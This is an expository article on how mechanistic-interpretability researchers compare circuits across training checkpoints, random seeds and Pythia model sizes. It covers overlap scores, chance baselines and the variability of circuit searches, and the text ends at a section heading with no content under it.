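# Comparing and matching circuits across training checkpoints and models of different sizes

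## What a circuit is, and why two models' parts do not correspond

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out what computation it performs. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that is enough to produce one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Finding one takes a lot of work, and researchers have mostly done it in a single model at the end of its training. The results are more useful if they carry over to other models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces the hope that they will to the universality hypothesis of 2020, that analogous features and circuits recur across networks. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and start again whenever those models changed. The hypothesis's original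 proponents raised this worry, and Trott (2025) takes it up in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

Testing the hypothesis requires a way to decide whether a circuit in one network is the same as a circuit in another. This is hard because the parts of two networks usually have no common labels.

### Transformers and their circuits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and adds to that vector layer by layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, all of which read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far and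 adds a transformed mixture of their vectors, combined according to those weights. Four matrices define a head. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gets, and the value and output matrices determine what the head adds to the stream. An MLP block works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

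Each component reads a sum of earlier outputs, so one can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge carries one node's output to another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The count is so high because a head's queries, keys and values are three separate inputs, and each receives an edge from every component in the layers below. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits and reproduces the model's behaviour on one task.

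The best-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually score it by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 small favoured the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The paper traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that information to steer the name-mover heads' attention away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also has heads that lower the correct name's logit, and eight backup heads that take over name-moving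 only after researchers disable the regular name movers.

To check a proposed circuit, researchers measure its faithfulness: how much of the task performance remains when corrupted activations replace everything outside the circuit. The corrupted activations come from a second prompt that calls for a different answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, for instance, change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right continuation. In Hanna and colleagues' notation, node $v$ receives the input

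$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u ,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge lies in the circuit and 0 if it does not. If $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts and $m$ is the score with only the circuit intact, the normalised faithfulness is $(m-b')/(b-b')$. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. The IOI circuit reached 87% by a slightly different test, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the outside activations with averages over many prompts.

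A model can contain more than one faithful circuit for the same task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two separate circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either succeeds, so each circuit passes the faithfulness test alone. They found something similar in their own work, where a smaller IOI circuit without the backup and opposing heads was about as faithful as the full set of 26. A search might therefore return one circuit in one model and the other in a second model, even though both models contain both.

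### How researchers find circuits

The direct method is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt, replaces the signal along a single edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much the score changes. If the change exceeds a chosen threshold, the edge goes into the circuit. This takes a lot of compute because each edge needs its own run, and a larger model has more edges and uses more compute per run.

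Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is $(z'_u-z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$, which is how far corruption would move the signal, multiplied by the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. The estimate fails where the loss is flat at the clean prompt but changes further towards the corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts; five were enough in their tests. To select a circuit, they add edges greedily by absolute score, so that edges with a harmful effect also count, and then prune nodes that lack an incoming or an outgoing connection. Tigges and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest circuit that retains 80% of the model's performance,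 starting with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges. The 80% threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would give a larger circuit in the same model.

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and one head may take part in many unrelated behaviours. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides finer units. It is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and in good cases it corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers can use these features instead of heads as the nodes of a circuit, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines IOI in GPT-2 small at the feature level. However, the dictionary is learned in a separate training run, and the order of its entries is arbitrary.

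### Checkpoints, seeds and sizes

Researchers usually compare circuits using Pythia, a suite of open models made for research on training and scale (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each run covers about 300 billion tokens and has 154 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, all with new seeds. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights; in these runs it also changes how documents are packed into training batches. One can therefore compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints, with a model of the same size trained from another seed, or with a larger model, and each comparison is difficult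 in a different way.

Two checkpoints of one training run share their component labels. Head 6 of layer 4, written (4,6), occupies the same slot in both, and its later weights are its earlier ones after further updates. One can therefore list the nodes of both circuits and count how many coincide. But a label identifies only the slot, not what the head in it does. In Pythia-160m, Tigges and colleagues saw (4,6) become a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stop being one at about 30 billion. Comparing circuits by label can thus overstate change when one head takes over another's work, and miss it when a head stays in the circuit but begins to do something else.

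Between seeds even the labels stop corresponding. The reason is visible in the formula for an attention layer, which Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write as a sum over its $h$ heads:

$$\mathrm{MHA}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_{Q,i}\,(XW_{K,i})^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)XW_{V,i}W_{O,i}.$$

Here $X$ is the layer's input, $d_h$ is the width of a head, and the four $W$ matrices are the query, key, value and output matrices of head $i$. The heads' outputs are summed, so reordering the heads does not change the function. Pythia-160m has twelve heads in each layer, which can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways. Across its twelve layers, this gives roughly $10^{104}$ differently labelled copies of the same model, and nothing in training favours one copy over another. Head (4,6) in one run is therefore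 no more likely to correspond to head (4,6) in a second run than to any other head in layer 4 of that run.

Heads can be exchanged only as whole units. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports a numerical check in which exchanging two complete heads preserved the result, while exchanging a single coordinate between heads changed the attention output. Within each head, one can also multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and the key matrix by $M^{-\top}$, because the two cancel in the product that determines attention. The value and output matrices allow a similar change. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that, outside a negligible set of exceptional weights, head permutations and such within-head maps are the only symmetries of an attention layer. Pythia encodes word order by rotating queries and keys, which leaves far fewer choices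 of $M$ but does not affect the permutations. One can also permute the neurons of an MLP block, or rotate the entire residual stream if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. Raw weights and raw activations, like labels, therefore can't be compared directly across seeds.

Li and Shen averaged the weights of two separately trained Pythia-160m models, one of which had seen a deduplicated version of the training text. The original models had perplexities, a measure of prediction error, of 71 and 64, while the average had a perplexity of about 36,000. After they aligned the two models using transformations that leave each one's function unchanged, the average scored 73. The jump to 36,000 is good evidence that the models' raw coordinates disagree. The drop to 73 is weaker evidence that the two models are the same network in different coordinates, because Li and Shen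 tuned the alignment to lower the loss of weighted averages of the models on the same collection of text, and some unequally weighted averages then scored 45, better than either original. Matching by weight similarity alone had hardly helped. For the 410-million-parameter pair, the aligned average answered 60% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for one of the original models.

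Models of different sizes have different numbers of parts. The figures come from Biderman and colleagues, and the totals are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Width of residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 48 | 512 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
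| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 5,120 |

If every head of Pythia-160m were matched to a different head of Pythia-2.8b, 880 heads of the larger model would be left over. The number of heads also doesn't rise steadily with model size. Pythia-1b has fewer heads than Pythia-160m, but each is four times as wide, so a single head there could conceivably do what several do in the smaller model. Layer numbers don't correspond either, since layer 6 is halfway up Pythia-160m but near the bottom of Pythia-2.8b. Even models with the same number of layers and heads can differ in structure. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but Pythia computes attention and MLP in parallel, so its graph has no edges from a layer's heads to the MLP block of the same layer.

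### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Without shared labels, a claim that two circuits are the same has to rest on something else. Trott, borrowing from the way neuroscientists classify cells across animals, proposes five axes along which circuits might correspond. For the name movers of the IOI circuit, claims of the five kinds could run as follows:

- Function: both models have heads that attend to the right name and copy it.
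- Position: in both models these heads sit about two-thirds of the way up.
- Development: in both models they appear after some 5 billion tokens of training.
- Relations: in both models they depend on S-inhibition heads in earlier layers.
- Weight space: in both models their matrices lie in the same region of the space of possible weights.

The weight-space claim is not well defined until we account for symmetries, because reordering heads or changing coordinates changes the weights without changing what the model computes.

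Two models can match on one axis and differ on another. GPT-2 small and Pythia both have copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict again. These heads have the same function in both models but relate differently to the rest of the circuit. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the correct name and hurt performance on IOI, whereas in Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found, they lower the score of the wrong name and help. In Trott's own example, heads that attend to the previous token emerge at about the same point in training across seeds but often in different layers, so they match in time but often not in place.

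Trott treats function as the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same, with the other axes as further evidence. This is reasonable but leaves open how narrowly to define the function. More heads will fit "copies a name" than "copies the name that S-inhibition heads have left unsuppressed". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares models by their mechanistic interpretations instead of their parts, using a method that tries to detect whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either of them.

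Any method for comparing circuits has to specify both the respect in which they are compared and a baseline for the score. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen half of a model's nodes, they will on average share about a third of all the nodes that occur in either. Perfect agreement between two models is too much to expect, because even repeating a search on one unchanged model with different prompts may not return the same circuit. An overlap of 0.4 could therefore be close to chance in one study and close to the attainable maximum in another.

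## Overlap of edges and nodes

Checkpoints from one training run share component labels, so the simplest way to compare their circuits is to count the nodes or edges they have in common. There are several ways to turn this count into a score. The same two circuits can look nearly identical or mostly different, depending on whether nodes or edges are counted and which score is used.

### Jaccard index and containment

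Suppose that one circuit has $a$ edges, the other has $b$, and $c$ edges belong to both. The Jaccard index is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit:

$$J=\frac{c}{a+b-c}.$$

Containment, which some papers call intersection over minimum, is the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one:

$$C=\frac{c}{\min(a,b)}.$$

Both scores are 0 when the circuits share nothing. The Jaccard index is 1 only if the circuits are identical, whereas containment is 1 whenever the larger circuit includes all of the smaller one. If the circuits differ in size, the Jaccard index cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger.

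GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. If a circuit has 400 of them at one checkpoint and a later search returns the same 400 plus 400 new ones, the Jaccard index is 400/800, or 0.5. If the later circuit instead has 400 edges, 267 of them old, the index is 267/533, also about 0.5. The later circuit keeps every old edge in the first case but replaces a third of them in the second. Containment separates the two cases, at 1 and 0.67, but it stays at 1 however many edges the circuit gains, as long as the old ones remain. A paper that gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ lets the reader calculate either score.

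The choice of score can change how similar two circuits appear. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf et al., 2025) compares two circuits in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one that detects a mistake in a worked sum, such as "5 + 8 = 16", and one that detects a mistake in the final answer. The circuits have 245 and 53 edges, respectively, and share 49. The paper cites their containment of 0.92 in support of a single error-detection circuit. Their Jaccard index works out at only 0.20, and it could not have exceeded 0.22 for circuits of these sizes.

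The way the circuits were built also favours high containment. The smaller circuit includes only edges found in separate searches on all eight prompt templates, while the larger one includes edges found in at least five of those searches. Edges found in every search are probably also the most likely to appear in another circuit. A further test provides better evidence for a single circuit, because the 49 shared edges alone retained about 79% and 83% of the model's performance on the two kinds of error.

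### Overlap expected by chance

To judge an overlap of, say, 0.3, one needs to know what two unrelated circuits would score. The usual stand-in for unrelated circuits is a pair of random subsets. Draw $a$ edges at random from a model's $N$ edges, and then independently draw $b$. Any given edge lands in the first set with probability $a/N$ and in the second with probability $b/N$, so it lands in both with probability $ab/N^2$. Adding this up over all $N$ edges gives an expected overlap of $ab/N$. With this in place of $c$, the Jaccard index expected by chance is

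$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{ab/N}{a+b-ab/N},$$

and if both circuits contain the same fraction $p$ of the edges, it simplifies to $p/(2-p)$. The result is approximate because the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages. For circuits of realistic size the error is tiny. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, compared the formula with 2,000 simulated draws for each of a number of circuit pairs, and the two agreed to within 0.001.

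Two random circuits have an expected Jaccard index of 0.026 if each holds 5% of a model's edges, and 0.33 if each holds 50%. The chance level for containment is $\max(a,b)/N$, the larger circuit's share of the graph. A circuit with 90% of a model's edges will therefore contain about 90% of even an unrelated edge set.

For the two GPT-2 small examples, the numbers are as follows.

| Pair of circuits | Shared edges | Jaccard | Containment | Jaccard by chance | Multiple of chance |
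|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 edges inside 800 | 400 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.0083 | 60 |
| 400 edges and 400 edges | 267 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.0062 | 81 |

The last column is the Jaccard index divided by its chance value. This ratio is higher for the pair with replaced edges than for the pair without any, but only because the first pair's circuits are smaller and so overlap less by chance.

Circuits overlap by chance much more in their nodes than in their edges. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting the input, the output, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A circuit of 800 edges contains 2.5% of the model's edges but could easily include half of its nodes. Two random circuits like this would have a Jaccard index of about 0.012 for edges and 0.33 for nodes. A score of 0.4 would be about 30 times the chance level for edges but only slightly above it for nodes.

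The chance level also depends on which graph a paper uses. Senthil Kumar counts only 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, because the graph has one input per attention layer instead of three per head. Two 400-edge circuits that share 267 edges have a Jaccard index of 0.5 in either graph, but this is 4.6 times chance in the smaller graph and 81 times chance in the larger one. Multiples of chance are therefore not comparable between papers that use different graphs.

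### Following a circuit from checkpoint to checkpoint

The study by Tigges and colleagues is the starting point for this kind of measurement over training. They searched for circuits in the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all the saved checkpoints, on four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year. For every model and task, they measured how well the circuit's nodes at each checkpoint matched those at earlier ones.

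They smoothed the Jaccard index with a decay factor of 0.5, but the paper's prose and its printed formula describe different calculations. According to the prose, the value at a checkpoint is a weighted average of its similarity to every earlier checkpoint. The printed formula is

$$\hat{x}_t=0.5\,x_{t-1}+0.5\,x_t,$$

which averages only two neighbouring values of the unsmoothed index. An ordinary exponential average would have the previous smoothed value, $\hat{x}_{t-1}$, as the first term on the right, so perhaps the formula just lacks a hat. Even with the hat, it would average a series of past comparisons, whereas the prose describes comparing today's circuit with each of its predecessors.

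Suppose that a circuit has 40 nodes and that 10 new nodes replace 10 of them at checkpoint $t$. The Jaccard index between the old and new circuits is 30/50, or 0.6. The change could be permanent, or the original nodes could return at the next checkpoint. The table gives the scores for both cases at checkpoints $t$, $t+1$ and $t+2$. It assumes that the circuit was stable for a long time before the change, and that the calculation in the text uses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

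| Calculation | Permanent change | Swap lasting one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing, each checkpoint against the last | 0.60, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.60, 1.00 |
| Formula as printed | 0.80, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Ordinary exponential average | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.85 |
| Weighted average over all earlier checkpoints | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

The calculation in the prose produces exactly the same curve for both histories. With the ordinary exponential average, the brief swap never lowers the curve below 0.7, so a reader could mistake it for a small fluctuation. In every version, the curve also returns to about 1 soon after a permanent change. A high smoothed score therefore means only that the circuit has changed little in the last few checkpoints, not that it still resembles the circuit from early in training.

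Tigges and colleagues found higher overlap scores and fewer sharp drops in the larger models. The curves for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m were the most volatile. The pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. They also plotted an unsmoothed index that compares each checkpoint with the final one. It fluctuated more, and they concluded that components swap at every checkpoint. Some of that fluctuation may come from rerunning the search rather than from training.

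A different way to follow a circuit is to count changes directly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, a different team from the one behind the IOI circuit, define a change rate over $n$ steps between consecutive checkpoints:

$$R=\frac{100\%}{n\,m}\,(d_1+d_2+\dots+d_n).$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of edges (or nodes) that change at step $k$, and $m$ is the number in the initial circuit. The definition does not specify whether replacing one edge counts as one change or two (a deletion and an addition). If it counts as two and the circuit's size stays fixed, a 20% change rate in a single step corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.82.

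The change rate is an average over steps, so it cannot distinguish a circuit that drifts from one that flips back and forth. For example, a 400-edge circuit might replace 40 edges at each of ten steps. If each step replaces original edges with new ones, none of the original edges are left at the end. If the same 40 edges leave and return in turn, the last circuit is identical to the first. Also reporting the overlap between the first and last circuits would distinguish the two cases.

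### Why edges change more than nodes

Wang and colleagues applied the change rate to fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a particular task. They trained Pythia-1.4b on five kinds of mathematical problem, on which its initial accuracy was between 16% and 40%. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. At the start and at ten later checkpoints, they took the top 5% of edges as the circuit. The number of changes between successive checkpoints fell during training, as expected of a circuit that is settling. On sums, number sequences and least common multiples, the change rate of edges was two to three times that of nodes. They conclude that edges are the main drivers of the adaptation.

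Edges would change faster than nodes even without any such mechanism. A node leaves the circuit only when it loses all its edges or, if the search prunes nodes that lack an input or an output, all the edges on one side. If a node has three outgoing edges, each with an independent one-in-five chance of dropping out, it loses all three less than 1% of the time. New nodes are also rare, because most new edges will connect nodes that are already in the circuit.

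Wang and colleagues' circuits are also dense. Counted the same way as GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, Pythia-1.4b has about 231,500 edges, along with 410 nodes. A 5% circuit therefore has about 11,600 edges, or an average of 28 outgoing edges per node. If fine-tuning shuffled these edges at random, the change in edges would probably exceed the change in nodes by more than a factor of two or three. The reported factor therefore does not show that rewiring drives the adaptation, and may instead mean that the nodes that come and go are attached to the circuit by only an edge or two. A suitable baseline would shuffle the initial circuit's edges at the observed rate and count how many nodes change as a result.

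The study has better evidence that edge changes carry useful information. Wang and colleagues picked the five layers with the largest edge changes and gave the LoRA matrices in those layers more capacity. On sums with numbers up to 300, the model reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the extra capacity. The difference was larger for number sequences (92.2% versus 81.7%) and very small for multiplication and division (96.0% versus 95.5%). This comparison does not depend on nodes changing less than edges, and it suggests that the edge changes happen in layers that matter for learning the task. Because it compares whole layers, it can't show that any particular edge was important.

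### Are circuits in larger models more stable?

Tigges and colleagues' finding that larger models have more stable circuits is open to a similar objection. They also found that larger models have larger circuits, and circuit size itself affects the Jaccard index. If the search swaps one node at every checkpoint in every model, the index between neighbouring checkpoints is 9/11, or 0.82, for a 10-node circuit and 99/101, or 0.98, for a 100-node circuit. The larger circuit's curve would be higher and smoother even though the same number of nodes changed in both models.

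Size also affects how much two circuits overlap by chance. Two random circuits that each hold 30% of a model's nodes have an expected index of 0.18, and at 60% it is 0.43. The expected index depends on the fraction of nodes in each circuit, which need not grow with the model, because larger models usually have more nodes in total. Chance could therefore raise the index more for larger models or for smaller ones. One could check this by drawing random node sets with the same sizes as the circuits at each pair of checkpoints and measuring how far the real overlap exceeds the random one. One could also cut every circuit to the same number of nodes before comparing. Until someone does this, it is hard to say how much of the apparent stability comes from training.

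The link between model size and circuit size is less certain than the reported correlations suggest. Tigges and colleagues averaged each circuit's node count over all checkpoints and found that the averages correlated with model size at 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. But Pythia has only six sizes in the range they studied, and with six points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for the task with years does. The averages also include checkpoints from before the models had learned the tasks, when the circuits are generally not meaningful, as Tigges and colleagues say. Within single runs, circuit size sometimes stayed level and sometimes fluctuated widely, with no clear pattern by model or task.

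### Comparing every checkpoint with the final circuit

Tigges and colleagues compared every earlier circuit with the one at the end of training, using nodes and, in a weighted version, edges. The usual weighted Jaccard index takes the smaller of each edge's importance scores in the two circuits, adds these up over all edges, and divides by the sum of the larger scores, so a weak edge that crosses the selection threshold hardly affects the result. Similarity to the final circuit rose over training for both nodes and edges, and the weighted edge curves were smoother than the node curves. The paper describes this as a slow drift towards the final circuit, with components swapping along the way.

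Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, used the same comparison to study continual pretraining, in which a finished model trains on new text. They trained four models on short biographies they had written of 50,000 people, most of them fictional and the rest celebrities with invented details. At each stage they searched for the circuit that recalls a person's city, field of study or employer. For each model, they fixed the number of edges at a level where the circuit achieved over 70% of the model's performance.

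If all circuits are fixed at the same size, one can't contain another unless the two are identical, so any drop in overlap means edges were replaced. The Jaccard index and containment then carry the same information, since $J=C/(2-C)$. The table gives the sizes and the chance values calculated from them.

| Model | Edges in model | Edges in circuit | Jaccard by chance | Training epochs | Slowdown at epoch |
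|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 8,000 | 0.14 | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 231,877 | 20,000 | 0.045 | 15 | 4 |
| TinyLlama | 742,996 | 50,000 | 0.035 | 10 | 1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 886,597 | 50,000 | 0.029 | 7 | 1 |

In all four models, node and edge overlap with the final circuit rose throughout training, and the rise slowed at about the epochs in the last column. Ou and colleagues also found that importance became concentrated on fewer of a circuit's edges, and that this trend slowed at the same epochs. They interpret the turning point as a shift from forming a circuit to optimising it.

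Rising overlap with the final circuit is weak evidence that a circuit is settling, because overlap would rise even if the circuit never settled. Checkpoints near the end have had little time to differ from the last one. Consider a circuit that replaces a random 5% of its edges at every checkpoint. Its Jaccard index with the final circuit is about 0.22 twenty checkpoints before the end, 0.43 ten checkpoints before and 0.90 one checkpoint before. If training ran for longer, the final circuit would be different, and the curve would rise just as steeply towards it.

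The shape of the curve is more informative. Under constant turnover, the curve gets steeper towards the end, but Ou and colleagues saw it flatten after the turning point. They used a constant learning rate, so the flattening does not come from a schedule that shrinks the updates over time. This makes real stabilisation more plausible in their models. Other studies could run a simple check by plotting the overlap between checkpoints a fixed distance apart, which stays level under constant turnover.

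Ou and colleagues also tested whether the turning point affected the circuit's performance. They took GPT-2 small's edge sets from the start of training, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end. They then ran the model at each checkpoint with only one set of edges intact at a time, and counted how often the right answer was among its ten most likely next tokens. The two later sets performed 54% better on average than the two earlier ones, so the new edges were not just equally good alternatives to the old ones.

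In a follow-up experiment, they trained GPT-2 small for ten more epochs on a new set of biographies and compared its circuits with the final circuit of the first run. They report that the circuits adjusted more than 60% of their edges, but this figure is ambiguous. If training replaced 60% of the edges, the Jaccard index would be 0.25, not far above the chance value of 0.14. If 60% is instead one minus the Jaccard index, the quantity they plotted, training replaced only 43% of the edges.

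### One result on three scores

Senthil Kumar's circuits show that the same results can give very different impressions. *Circuit Condensation* describes a training method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. The method removes the least important edges in rounds, and after each round it trains a small adapter so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's outputs. Senthil Kumar ran it on eight models and four tasks, with three seeds for each combination. The seeds changed only this additional training, and all three runs started from the same pretrained model, so edge labels correspond across runs. Two of the tasks are new here: induction, where the model continues a repeated pair of words, and docstring, where it fills in an argument name in the documentation of a Python function. All values are medians.

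| Task | Edges in circuit | Containment | Edge Jaccard | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 38 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 234 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 |
| Induction | 98 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 |
| Docstring | 497 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 |

The three scores for IOI all correctly describe the same circuits, but each gives a different impression of how much the three seeds agree. Taken alone, the containment of 0.93 suggests that the seeds find practically the same circuit, the Jaccard index of 0.53 suggests that about half of the edges depend on the seed, and an overlap of 205 times chance suggests overwhelming agreement. The ranking of the tasks also depends on the score. IOI has the lowest Jaccard index of the four tasks but the second-highest multiple of chance, while docstring has the second-highest Jaccard index and the lowest multiple.

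Circuit size explains most of this. Small circuits overlap very little by chance, so their actual overlap can be a very large multiple of the chance level. For docstring, dividing the table's median Jaccard index by its multiple gives a chance level of about 0.017, so even identical circuits would score only around 59 times chance. For IOI, the maximum is nearly 390 times chance. The Jaccard index for IOI is low partly because the circuits differ in size. In Llama-3.2-3B, the three seeds produced IOI circuits of 8, 10 and 267 edges. If the 8-edge circuit lay entirely inside the 267-edge one, containment would be 1, the Jaccard index would be 0.03, and the multiple of chance would be 78. When sizes differ this much, they are probably the most important thing to report.

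Containment can also mislead if it is always measured as a share of the same circuit. Senthil Kumar compared each condensed circuit with an ordinary circuit from the original model and measured the share of the condensed circuit that lay inside the ordinary one. The median was 100%, compared with 8% expected by chance. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, however, the share was 57%, and it could not have exceeded 58% because one condensed circuit had 595 edges and the ordinary circuit had only 343. Measured as a share of the smaller circuit, the same overlap is about 99%. Senthil Kumar adds that overlap is not proof that the edges still perform the same computation, because the weights behind them have changed.

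Overlap far above chance is also weak evidence that two circuits match, because any search will tend to favour some edges whatever the task, such as those that carry strong signals to the output. Wang and colleagues found that the 100 most important edges for addition and subtraction and the 100 most important for multiplication and division had 51 in common. Random sets of 100 edges from the same graph would share 0.04 on average, so the circuits for two different tasks overlapped more than a thousand times as much as chance predicts. Even addition and number sequences shared 42. A circuit for another task in the same model is therefore a more useful baseline than a random subset. If two checkpoints' circuits for one task overlap no more than circuits for two different tasks do, there is little reason to call them the same circuit.

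In the same data, the score depends on how many of the top-ranked edges are kept. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit for two-step problems, such as "(61 − 45) × 45", with the merged circuits for the two operations. The two-step and merged circuits shared 69 of their top 100 edges, 259 of their top 500 and 470 of their top 1,000. The Jaccard index therefore falls from 0.53 to 0.35 to 0.31, although the rankings are the same. Studies that keep more edges may thus report lower overlap even if the models changed in the same way.

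### Models of different sizes

All these scores require both circuits to be drawn from the same list of parts. Models of different sizes have no such list, so the number of shared edges is undefined, as are the Jaccard index, containment and the chance level that depends on $N$. Tigges and colleagues compared models of different sizes only indirectly, by computing overlap between checkpoints within each model and then comparing the resulting curves.

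Software won't necessarily flag a comparison between heads that share only a label. Head (4,6) exists in both Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8b, so a program that intersects two lists of labels will return an overlap score, but that score only reflects which labels happen to coincide. This is also true of two models of equal size trained from different seeds, where the score is easier to mistake for a real match because the two graphs look identical.

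A meaningful overlap score requires first matching the components of the two models, or sorting them into groups that exist in both, such as name movers and S-inhibition heads. The score then depends on how good the matching is. Grouping also raises the overlap expected by chance, because there are fewer nodes and edges to choose from. Suppose a set of groups allows 15 different connections and each model's circuit uses 10 of them. Two random choices of 10 would share 6.7 connections on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.5. Circuits from models of different sizes can therefore appear to agree well just because the groups are broad.

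## How much circuits differ when the model has not changed

Two checkpoints' circuits may overlap only partly because training changed the circuit, or because the search returns a somewhat different circuit each time. To find out which, one can search a single checkpoint repeatedly and measure how much the resulting circuits overlap. This overlap is often far below 1, and it limits how much overlap one can expect between two checkpoints.

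### Why repeated searches disagree

The effect of corrupting an edge varies from prompt to prompt, even among prompts for the same task. Researchers usually want one circuit for the whole task, so they average each edge's effect over a sample of prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as an ordinary estimation problem. The quantity that the search is after is

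$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\big[S(e,x,x')\big],$$

where $S(e,x,x')$ is the effect of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with corrupted version $x'$, and the average runs over all the prompts that one could have used for the task. With a sample of $n$ prompts, one gets only an estimate of $\mu_e$. Its standard error is $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the edge's effect across prompts.

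To measure this spread, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, for IOI and for the task of completing a range of years. This takes two forward passes per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. When they used EAP to approximate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Edge effects vary between prompts even when measured exactly, and the approximation adds noise. Doubling the relative spread quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same precision.

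The last step of the search either keeps or drops each edge, so a small error in an edge's score can leave it out of the circuit. Suppose that an edge's true average effect is 10% above the cutoff and that the standard deviation of its effect across prompts equals its mean. With 70 prompts, the standard error is 12% of the mean, and the edge falls below the cutoff in about 22% of searches. If the standard deviation is half the mean, this happens in about 6%. Searches rarely disagree about edges far from the cutoff, so most of the disagreement comes from edges near it. If there are many of these, two searches can return quite different circuits even though no edge's score has changed much.

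### A hundred searches of the same model

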